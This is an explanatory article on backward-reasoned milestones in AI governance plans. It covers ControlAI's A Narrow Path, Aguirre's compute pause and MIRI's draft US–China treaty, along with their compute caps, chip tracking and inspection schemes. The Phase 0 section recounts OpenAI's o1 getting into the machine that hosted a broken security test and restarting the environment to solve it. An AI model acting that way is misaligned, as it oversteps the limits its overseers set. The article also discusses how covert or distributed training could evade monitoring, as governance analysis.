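# Backward-reasoned milestones in AI governance and safety roadmaps

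## What it means to reason backward to a milestone

Backcasting is planning that starts from a desired future and works backward to the steps needed to reach it. Since about 2023, governments, AI companies and research groups have published plans of this kind for artificial intelligence. Some start from a treaty whose limits each side can check, and others from the year by which a company wants to have solved a research problem. A milestone is a checkable step along the way that must be completed before a later step or a given date.

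The method comes from energy policy. Amory Lovins reasoned this way in the 1970s, and John Robinson named the practice in 1982. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed it for changes 20 to 100 years ahead. Several of the AI plans span only a few years, so a one-year error in a single step matters much more.

A forecast, unlike a backcast, starts from the present and works towards whatever will probably happen, welcome or not. One research group has written one of each. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* forward, one period at a time, without steering for any particular ending, though they later added a second, more hopeful branch. They stated that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation". The same group's *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) describes a deal between the US and China that delays superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best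 humans at virtually every task, until 2040. The group calls this scenario "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They don't expect governments to adopt the deal, but they do predict what would follow if governments adopted it. A backcast therefore still contains forecasts, and a reader who wants the same future can reject the plan because those forecasts look wrong.

### The AI terms the plans rely on

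The terms for advanced AI are less settled than they appear in the plans. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists 101 definitions of 69 such terms. Its definitions of superintelligence mostly require a system to outperform people in nearly all fields, but they differ on how much better it must be.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the intentions can also be those of a particular community or of society as a whole. A system could therefore meet a milestone like "alignment solved" by its developer's standard but not by anyone else's.

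Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI. People often count it in chips, using Nvidia's H100 processor as the unit, or in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers over a huge body of data, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total FLOP it used. Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, nearly seventy times as much. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Compute is attractive to treaty planners because it is physical. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that frontier training currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes a project fairly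 visible to other countries, though they warn that this could change.

"Frontier model" is the slipperiest of these terms. Roughly, it means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, but LawAI distinguishes three ways to make that precise:

- by training compute, for example every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP;
- by comparison with the best existing models;
- by dangerous abilities, such as being able to help design chemical weapons.

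The choice affects what a milestone can be. Inspectors can check a compute figure, but a given amount of compute may not correspond for long to the abilities that worried people. A comparison with the best models shifts whenever somebody releases a better one. A test for dangerous abilities is closest to the concern, but it depends on evaluations that can find those abilities in advance. A FLOP limit written into a plan for 2030 may need repeated revision. In the 1990s, the US controlled exports of "high-performance computers" using an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade.

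### The parts of a backward chain

In the UK government's workshop guide *Backcasting*, participants spend 40 to 50 minutes building a timeline backward. They ask what needed to happen, then what had to happen before that to make it possible. A planner who wants dates from this exercise has to define its parts more exactly.

The end state is the future the planner wants, described precisely enough that people could tell whether they had reached it. A required condition is something that must be true for the end state to hold. A dependency exists when one step cannot begin or finish until another is complete. A step's lead time runs from the decision to start it until the result is usable, so it includes budgeting, hiring and purchasing as well as the work itself. The latest start date is the date the result is needed minus the lead time. Professional schedulers do this calculation across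 a whole project, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Glossary* calls it the backward pass.

Vagueness can enter a roadmap through its required conditions. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) defined several such conditions for a set of AI scenarios that were neither forecasts nor backcasts, and some of its definitions are easier to check than others. A "multilateral AI safety agreement" exists if at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, establish a binding framework that restricts AI development above some threshold. Anyone with the text and the list of signatories can check that. "Scalable alignment" exists if someone knows a method that robustly makes AI systems share their developer's goals, even at levels of ability where humans can no longer give accurate feedback. It's hard to see how anyone could test this, because the condition includes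 systems whose work humans can no longer grade.

Suppose a limit on the size of training runs must be in force in January 2030, along with verification that the parties to the agreement are complying. Verification relies on monitoring devices in data centres, which nobody has built yet. Developing the devices takes 18 months and installing them takes 12.

| Step | Lead time | Must be complete by | Latest start date |
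| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Develop the monitors | 18 months | January 2029 | July 2027 |
| Install the monitors | 12 months | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| Verified limit in force | none | January 2030 | – |

The last row has no lead time because it is a date and requires no work. If we count back from that date, installation has to start by January 2029. The monitors have to exist by then, so development has to start by July 2027. A planner in December 2026 has about seven months to spare. After July 2027, each month of delay in development postpones the limit by a month, unless someone shortens a later step.

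The answer also depends on how strict the dependency is. The table assumes that installers can do nothing until the monitors are finished. If they could lay cables and fit housings during the last six months of development, the two steps together would take 24 months, and development could start as late as January 2028. This only helps if the cables and housings still suit the final design. Real plans have many interdependent steps, some running in parallel, but the subtraction is the same wherever there is a date to subtract from. Some plans replace the calendar date with a trigger, an observed event or measurement that sets off a planned action.

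### Four questions to put to a plan

The table looks tidy, and it leaves out most of what could go wrong. Four questions bring that out:

1. Is the step necessary?
2. Do the steps together suffice?
3. Can people finish each one in time?
4. Is someone responsible for it?

If the answer is no, or nobody has shown that it is yes, the chain has a gap, meaning a link that is unproved, insufficient, too slow or nobody's responsibility.

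The example does badly on all four. The monitors may not be necessary, since inspectors might be able to verify the limit by visiting data centres and reading electricity records. The steps are certainly not sufficient, because monitors in known data centres can't detect a covert project (secret AI development that breaks an agreement using hidden chips), and no step has governments agree to the limit. The 18-month timeline is someone's estimate for a device that does not exist. The table has no column for who does the work.

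That missing column is easy to overlook because ordinary project management assumes there is an owner. The first item in the GAO's *Ten Best Practices* is that a schedule should include every activity, whether the owner or a contractor performs it. A treaty between rival states has no such owner. One party may be counting on a step that the other party, or a chip company that did not sign the treaty, would have to pay for.

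Even careful plans can have missing steps. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which the AI Futures Project published in October 2025 while still writing its 2040 scenario, describes one in the group's own draft. The group wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outdo human programmers. It then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology, named after Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 US effort to speed up Covid vaccines. The group says this also changed its view of what people should work on now. The example supports the method, although it is the group's own report about its own plan.

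### Why a sound chain can still fail

Every link in a backward chain is a conditional of the form "to have B by this date, people must first do A", which can be true even if nobody does A. People may also strongly want an outcome that they think is unlikely. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports on a Policy Delphi (a structured survey meant to bring out disagreement among experts) about the future of European AI governance. The experts strongly supported international governance of AI and citizen participation in it, but rated these among the least probable developments. A backcast from either outcome could be free of logical errors and still describe a future that its own supporters don't expect.

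A plan can easily be unlikely to finish on time even when each step seems likely to. If a plan has five steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, all five will do so only about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). In practice the chances usually aren't independent, since one election could help or block several steps at once.

The people in a plan also have aims of their own. The AI Futures Project suggests asking of any scenario whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests. For example, countries that sign an AI agreement would be racing each other without it, so a planner should assume that they are looking for ways out. The group concedes that writing a plausible scenario in which a policy works is only a minimum standard. It also warns that people rate easily imagined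 events as more likely, so someone who writes a detailed plan may come to believe in it more than the evidence warrants.

Another problem is that planners often call a step "required" when it would only make success easier, or when their preferred route happens to include it. Strictly, a step is required only if the end state cannot be reached without it. Planners can test this by trying to write a believable route to the same end state that leaves the step out. If they succeed, the step is only helpful, and the argument for it has to be about how much it helps and what has to be given up for it.

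### Theories of victory

Some AI governance researchers use the term "theory of victory", borrowed from military strategy, for an account of the whole route to success. Katzke and Bullock (2024), in *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, split it into an endgame and a strategy for getting there. Their endgame is a state in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. The strategy has to be plausible, so it can't depend on persuading every major AI company to stop voluntarily at once. It also has to specify what people should do, which excludes hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. The whole theory should hold up under different assumptions about how fast AI advances and how hard it is to make safe.

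They discuss three candidates without choosing between them. One is a moratorium, in which countries jointly prevent AI development beyond some threshold. Another is an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled system or AI-enhanced agency with the power to enforce safety. The third is defensive acceleration, which means pushing protective uses of AI so that they stay ahead of harmful ones. The moratorium requires tight international control over compute. Defensive acceleration doesn't obviously require it, and a single country could create a Leviathan without a prior treaty. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, likewise hold that the policy objectives worth pursuing depend greatly on one's overall vision. Much of what reads as "required" in AI roadmaps is required only for a particular vision.

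Even within one theory, the steps depend on how the planner defines the end state, including how long a halt must last. A reader replying to Katzke and Bullock argued that a permanent moratorium would eventually have to cover personal computers and phones, because better algorithms keep raising what a small machine can do. The same reader estimated that a temporary moratorium might work for 10 or 20 years with controls on data centres alone.

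Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, set out four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI, and ask what preconditions would make each viable and what a successful end state would be. They favour building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development on demand, which countries would later use to halt it. They are unusually open about the plan's limits, and list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. After a halt, the world would still not know how to build superintelligence safely, and they think learning how could take decades of research.

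## A Narrow Path: prohibit first, build institutions second

Barnett and Scher want countries to build the means to halt AI development and use them later. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, would start with the prohibition. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, takes the risk of human extinction from AI as given. It proposes a response in three phases, numbered from zero, meant to deal with that risk for at least 20 years and leave the world stable.

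| Phase | Goal | Conditions | Main measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: Safety | Nobody develops superintelligence for 20 years | No AIs improving AIs; no AIs that can break out of their environment; no unbounded AIs; a limit on general intelligence | National prohibitions, licensing, a first treaty |
| 1: Stability | International oversight survives rivalry and rogue projects | Non-proliferation; an international structure; benefits for countries that cooperate | An International AI Safety Commission; GUARD, a joint research laboratory |
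| 2: Flourishing | Transformative AI under human control | A science that can measure and predict intelligence; AI that is safe by design | Research on measurement, specification and proof |

"Transformative AI" here means systems that could automate a great deal of human work but remain tools, short of superintelligence.

### What Phase 0 prohibits

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explained the Phase 0 conditions in an October 2024 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. The first two are included because breaking either would make every other limit useless. If AIs can improve other AIs, they can exceed any bounds a regulator sets. If a system can leave its computing environment, the controls on that environment no longer matter. Miotti gave the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a security test that was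 broken and could not be solved as set. The model got into the machine hosting the test, started a new copy of the environment and solved the problem there.

An "unbounded" AI is one whose developer can't show beforehand what it will be unable to do. AlphaFold is clearly bounded because it outputs only protein structures. Miotti thinks a general system could be bounded too, for example if its developer could prove that it had learned no chemistry.

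The ban on AIs improving AIs is the hardest to define. ControlAI limited it to "found systems", meaning AIs produced by mathematical optimisation rather than by people writing code, and told a critic that this left most harmless software alone. Another reader correctly pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system is a found system, but the rule restricts only what people use such systems for. Under it, GPT-4 could transcribe a meeting about GPT-5 but could not do much to help build GPT-5. Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic already used their models to speed up their own engineers. In June 2026, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) described the leading companies as "cutting humans out of the process of AI development". The ban would now have to end an established practice instead of stopping it from growing.

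For national governments, ControlAI condensed Phase 0 into a brief, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Governments would turn their existing AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three kinds of licence:

- a training licence, for models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- a compute licence, for data centres and cloud providers operating above 10^17 FLOP per second;
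- an application licence, for products that build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they add no significant capability.

The prohibitions would also cover models below these thresholds, and the regulator could withdraw licences, delete systems and pursue offenders in the criminal courts.

The first two thresholds work together. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in AI training, so a data centre with about a hundred of them would need a compute licence. A site just below that limit, running at full speed, would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10^25 FLOP. Miotti compares this kind of delay to nuclear "breakout time", the time a cheating state needs to make a bomb. The estimate holds only if the cheater uses one site and dangerous models still need that much compute. In case they come to need less, ControlAI proposes that the regulator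 treat any AI that outperforms human remote workers on the same tasks as having crossed the compute threshold.

### How the phases depend on each other

Phase 1 would create a commission modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would monitor stocks of compute and check that each country enforces the safety conditions. GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would do advanced research barred to private companies and share the results with member countries once they were proven safe. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) had already proposed a similar multinational consortium and a global cap on compute.

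Phase 2 depends on the time that Phases 0 and 1 provide. Miotti compares today's understanding of intelligence to the understanding of heat before thermometers, because developers can predict that a larger model will be better but not which abilities it will have. With a real measure of intelligence, regulators could locate the point where systems become able to overpower people and keep them some way below it, as engineers keep the load on a bridge below what it can bear.

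Phase 0 prohibits superintelligence and unbounded systems, but the science needed to recognise them arrives only in Phase 2. ControlAI covers this gap reasonably well by using compute as a stand-in and by putting the burden of proof on developers, who may not deploy a system unless they can show that it is bounded.

GUARD has a similar problem and less protection against it. The main reward for joining in Phase 1 is a share in its discoveries, which members receive only after somebody has proved them safe. That may be possible early on for narrow tools like AlphaFold, but the general systems that governments would most want can't be proved safe until Phase 2. A country deciding whether to join would therefore have to give up its own projects now for benefits with no delivery date.

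Phase 0 also cannot last without Phase 1. If a country limits itself while others race ahead, Miotti expects it to start questioning the point of its limits.

### Where the 20 years comes from

Asked why 20 years and not five or 50, Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the number was "essentially a forcing function". A planner who has to say whether a set of measures would stop superintelligence for 20 years can't just say that they would help a bit. That is a good argument for having a specific number, but it supports 15 or 30 years equally well.

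Miotti's reasons for choosing 20 years in particular are looser. He says that governments are slow, people underestimate how long projects take, and some experts consider even 20 years too short. He thinks that new institutions, global coordination and the scientific foundations could all be in place in less time. But he gave no separate estimate for any of them, and the science, for which Barnett and Scher allow decades, is the least predictable. ControlAI therefore assumed the 20-year figure, rather than deriving it from estimates of its parts, and then defended it as plausible.

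It's also doubtful that Phase 0 could hold for so long. One early reader of *A Narrow Path* thought its main weakness was that controls on large data centres can't easily block better algorithms. Miotti has since come close to agreeing, warning in June 2026 that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor. If so, a prohibition that relies on monitoring large data centres would fail long before its twentieth year.

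ControlAI said countries should act immediately but gave no calendar date for Phase 0. It expected superintelligence in three to 15 years, between late 2027 and late 2039. The Big Ask, the Friends of the Earth campaign that led to Britain's Climate Change Act, took three and a half years from launch to law, in one country and on a problem most politicians already accepted. If Phase 0 took as long, it would have had to start by spring 2024 to finish by late 2027, about six months before ControlAI published the plan. If superintelligence didn't arrive until late 2039, Phase 0 could start as late as 2036.

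### Aguirre's version: one country pauses first

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also wants to prohibit a class of systems before doing anything else. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines the class as systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability. Aguirre considers systems with one of these properties mostly fine and thinks those with two need careful management. He would keep the "gate" closed to systems with all three, including full artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Developers could still build a general system that only answers questions.

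Aguirre orders the steps differently. In an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, his example begins with the US executive branch acting alone. On national security grounds, it asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the US, do business there or use chips manufactured there. The US then urges other countries to do the same and tells them it may lift its pause if they refuse. Licensing follows within about a year. Aguirre would also prohibit anyone from running an AI faster than 10^20 FLOP per second.

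Aguirre's pause is easier to start than Phase 0. It needs only one government, which can use powers it already has, and in March 2025 the training limit was above the largest known runs, so obeying it would have burdened companies little at first. In June 2026 the Trump administration showed how fast such powers can work when it used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, which led the company to disable both. But that order restricted who could use finished models, while the pause would have to stop training. Because the pause is conditional, a single determined holdout could also end it.

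Aguirre also proposes strict liability for anyone who develops or operates a system with all three properties, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Liability would be joint and several, which would let a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible. Miotti sees a strong case for liability too, but doesn't trust incentives alone to restrain companies under competitive pressure, because he thinks every company already has an incentive to avoid extinction and they are racing anyway.

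### What ControlAI has obtained since

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out a deliberately simple method for getting Phase 0 into law. The first step is to design policies against superintelligence and its precursors. The second is to brief everyone relevant, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and ask each to take a public position.

The fullest count of results in Britain is in lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* ControlAI staff could comment on the post before publication, and both of its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded. Between December 2024 and May 2026, about three staff working on Parliament held more than 160 meetings. They collected signatures from 125 parliamentarians, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Nearly half of those who were not already supporters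 signed after a meeting. Two debates in the House of Lords followed.

For a campaign that started with no contacts, this is fast. But the statement they signed says superintelligent AI would compromise security and asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which is much less than Phase 0 calls for. The campaign has also mostly reached people who don't control the government's agenda. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

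The legislative proposals go further than the statement. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, similar to the "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher favour. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, restrict its precursors and require the government to seek a global ban. These measures cover most of Phase 0, but Sobel introduced them in a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law.

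Elsewhere the work is at an earlier stage. One staff member met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, which led to several hearings. In the US, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress by May 2026. Pinsent Masons reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders was expected to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, but said it was unlikely to pass given a Republican majority and an administration that wants faster AI development.

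### The agreement that Phase 0 already needs

Phase 0 can prevent superintelligence for 20 years only if every country able to build it takes part. Phase 1 is meant to get rival countries to take part and keep them in. Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), an entry in a June 2025 contest to find faults in the plan, raised a version of this problem, which is that states have too little incentive to join the Phase 0 treaty.

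ControlAI answers that countries can begin separately, each passing its own law, and that those that have done so build pressure for a treaty. This breaks the circle, since Britain doesn't need China's consent to pass a law. But the countries where a ban is easiest to pass are generally those with the least frontier development to give up. A British ban would stop little unless it changed minds in Washington and Beijing, and Miotti conceded in June that there was "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation". US and Chinese consent is the weakest part of the plan, and no measure in Phase 0 secures it.

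Miotti also argues from precedent, since countries did agree to nuclear inspections, a ban on biological weapons and bans on human cloning. The details are less encouraging. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons, whereas ControlAI is asking the leaders in AI to stop. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The world survived that violation, but if ControlAI's premises are right, it might not survive a single successful covert AI project.

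The organisation's work on middle powers, countries too weak to compete in the race themselves, is a more serious attempt at the problem because it doesn't assume that the superpowers will cooperate at the start. Its proposed agreement would take effect once the signatories had at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, they would impose sanctions and then complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The organisation hopes that one superpower will eventually join to avoid isolation, leaving the other exposed. Rich democracies could meet the GDP condition by themselves, but they would need India or several other large countries to meet the population condition.

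The proposal also has to work before a superpower believes that superintelligence is close and would bring total victory, because after that even complete isolation may not deter it. Nobody knows when that point will come. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers instead to help the US and bargain for a share of the gains, because the US needs them to beat China. A government that took this advice would have little reason to join an embargo against its main partner.

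## MIRI's draft treaty: a halt that has to be checkable when it begins

ControlAI would let countries pass their own bans and build towards a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, would start with the US and China, the two countries that ControlAI finds hardest to recruit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of 15 articles, under which the two countries would lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and stops research that leads towards superintelligence. Neither country trusts the other, so neither is likely to stop unless it can check, from the moment the halt begins, that the other has stopped too.

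### Four possible responses to advanced AI

The treaty develops "Off Switch and Halt", the scenario Barnett and Scher favour among the four in their May 2025 research agenda. In "US National Project", the US government races to build superintelligence first and then controls AI development everywhere. "Light-Touch" leaves companies largely in charge, much as they were in April 2026, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold back each other's projects by threatening to damage them.

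| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Authoritarian or other bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the team's own judgements. The team gave the halt low scores assuming that governments manage to impose one, and it lists the difficulty of doing so separately, as a drawback.

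The agenda also lists about 400 research questions. Those about a halt include what an Off Switch would consist of, whether the US should stop before other countries, which chips need monitoring, how long a cheater would need, and how far AI could spread before a halt became infeasible. Scher and colleagues answer some of these in the treaty. They estimate that a pause by the US alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. They therefore want the US and China to join from the start and nearly every other country to join soon after.

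### The limits and the reasons for them

Under the draft, nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. People may keep using existing models, but may not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

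Like ControlAI, the team uses compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. The 10^24 cap is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. The team thought models below the cap were safe with the algorithms of the time, and wanted some margin in case the algorithms improved. The 10^22 threshold is meant to spare hobbyists, since 16 H100 chips would need about a week to reach it. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24. Governments can't recall the ones whose developers have published the weights (the model's internal numbers), but they can stop anyone from improving them much.

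This cap is probably about a hundredth of the compute used by the largest training runs in 2025. Unlike Aguirre's limit of 10^27, it would stop every frontier developer immediately.

Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and performing 10^24 FLOP on them would take two years. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. The team thinks investigators could probably find 10,000 chips in one place easily, but might struggle to find fewer than 100. It expects even the limit of 16 to be challenging to enforce.

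### Working back from mutual confidence

Even if China has stopped all training above the cap, American officials need a reason to believe it, so inspectors have to see what China's chips are doing. To do that, they need to know where the chips are, which requires someone to have tracked them.

Tracking only new chips is not enough, even though they will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The team estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the cap in under three hours.

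New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines they require. Inspectors at a few plants could follow nearly every new AI chip from fabrication to installation, and the treaty would halt production anywhere they couldn't. This concentration is the only one of the treaty's preconditions that already holds. It may not last, because China is developing its own suppliers. MIRI warns that chip control becomes much less promising if the supply chain expands before governments act.

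Tamper-resistant monitors built into the chips might take two to five years to develop. The treaty would therefore begin with resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use. If these can't give enough assurance about a facility, its operator has to switch off the chips, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. This fallback makes the halt checkable on its first day without new technology, but it is expensive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) points out that it also removes the economic benefit of running existing models, which the treaty otherwise preserves.

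The provision for suspected secret sites is weaker. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a "challenge inspection" being called, up to 20 times a year. But calling one requires consensus on the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the US and China, so each can veto an inspection of its own territory, even though an inspection is the easiest way to settle a suspicion before it escalates. A veto would look suspicious, and the other country could still use its own intelligence services, impose sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the site.

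### Deadlines based on how fast a cluster could cheat

Countries would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find, register and consolidate every group of more than 16 chips. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. An appendix sets out a more detailed schedule, starting with the largest clusters.

| Cluster size (H100 equivalents) | Time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
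| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline falls at about the time when a cluster of that size could finish a prohibited run, or slightly before. The draft treaty sets these dates by working backward from the violation they have to prevent.

The appendix conflicts with the article, however. A country that took two years to find its smallest clusters would be on the appendix's schedule but in breach of the article's 120-day limit. The appendix also assumes that, before Day 1, governments will already be tracking clusters above 1,000 chips and will have prepared secure sites and trained staff. Nobody has estimated how long this preparation would take, and no treaty would yet require it.

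### What delay costs

Scher and colleagues believed that the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it when it was drafted. Their view rested on three conditions that can all change: frontier training needed thousands of expensive, specialised chips, existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, and large secret state data centres probably did not exist.

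Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. The team used an estimate of a threefold reduction each year, while Barnett cites estimates from three to 60. After a one-year delay, work that had taken 16 chips two years would take them eight months at the low end of that range and 12 days at the high end. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

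Officials could respond by lowering the cap and the permitted cluster size. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), this would hinder the search for hidden chips more than the monitoring of chips in declared facilities. Monitoring would remain feasible because inspectors already check each chip, although enforcement would cost more as more actors became able to cheat.

New training methods could also let a cheat spread the work over many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile". Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on hardware spread across continents. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, but a cheat could divide a run among several cloud providers in the same way and keep each part below the reporting limit. This would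 be illegal, because the treaty would count chips networked for one job as a single cluster, but inspectors would have to notice it.

The worst case is that someone trains a dangerous model before the treaty starts. A model that took 10,000 or more chips to train may run on a few, so governments would have to monitor far smaller clusters. Its weights might fit in about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Barnett classes the creation of such a model, like algorithmic progress, as almost impossible to reverse, but he thinks a government that refuses inspections today could later accept them.

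He also argues that there may be no visible point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. So he wants governments to start now on tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, developing monitors, requiring companies to report capabilities, and talking to China. This is a good argument for preparation that takes few resources, but it can't provide a latest start date because it depends on the deadline being unknown.

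### A ban on research is harder to check

Because better algorithms can undo the chip limits, the treaty also restricts research on distributed training, better AI chips, and ways to make general AI systems much more capable or cheaper to train. Applications such as drug discovery remain unrestricted. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum.

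The team thinks this is feasible because few people do the relevant work. It estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. Inspectors who read the code for a medium-sized training run might also spot an unfamiliar technique. The ban would probably stop most open, well-funded research, since most researchers want to stay within the law and keep their jobs.

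A small secret team, however, could test new ideas without anyone seeing its code, because runs below 10^22 FLOP require no report. Scher and colleagues concede that work on an alternative to today's methods might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. The figure of 5,000 also leaves out the chip industry, whose main firms employ about a million people. Some of the industry's manufacturing processes are also used for phone chips, so a ban on improving them could affect products well beyond AI.

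Even a fairly successful ban would become less effective over the decades the team has in mind. If it slowed algorithmic progress from a factor of three a year to 1.3, the compute needed for a given result would still fall about fourteenfold in ten years, and 16 chips could do in under two months what had once taken them two years.

Research by AI systems is the larger gap. Barnett accepts that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do the research. The treaty allows existing models to keep running because those of August 2025 didn't seem capable enough to matter. That reasoning was already doubtful by June 2026, when, according to Miotti, companies were handing AI development over to their models. If the treaty took effect with such models in use, a data centre doing permitted work could also be running AI research, and inspectors would have no human researchers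 to interview about it.

### Political will has to arrive early

The team said in 2025 that the political will for the treaty did not exist, and Scher and colleagues repeated this in the version they presented at a 2026 conference. They expect leaders to find the will once they understand the risk, since even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make them act. That prediction is doubtful, because a leader could accept the figure and still believe that their own scientists would be more careful than a rival's. An American president would also have to give up the US lead in AI, which the team counts among the treaty's drawbacks.

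An appendix describes a gradual route in six stages. The US and China begin with a joint declaration, early tracking of chips and research on verification. In the second stage they exchange confidential reports and give notice of large training runs, and in the third they negotiate limits and test the checks. The fourth stage is the full treaty, the fifth is work on the problems that make superintelligence unsafe, and the sixth is building it safely. None of the stages has a date, and the team calls the sequence hypothetical.

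The early stages are easier to start because they don't require anyone to believe AI could cause extinction, but they take time. The team notes that the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year for that long, 16 chips could do in under an hour what now takes them two years. An AI treaty modeled on START would therefore have to move much faster than START did.

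Barnett and Scher call buy-in from decision makers the most difficult hurdle, and it is the weakest part of the plan. The evidence most likely to persuade a sceptical government is an AI system doing something alarming, perhaps speeding up AI research on its own, but by then the treaty would be much harder to enforce. Job losses or misuse might turn the public against AI sooner, but Barnett also expects people to become more dependent on it and AI companies to gain influence.

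### What would end the halt

The articles themselves contain no conditions for lifting the restrictions. The treaty has unlimited duration, and a country may leave with 12 months' notice if it hands over or disables its large chip clusters. In the discussion that accompanies the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that leaders might set:

- an alignment research field that has solved problems successfully for years;
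- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI further.

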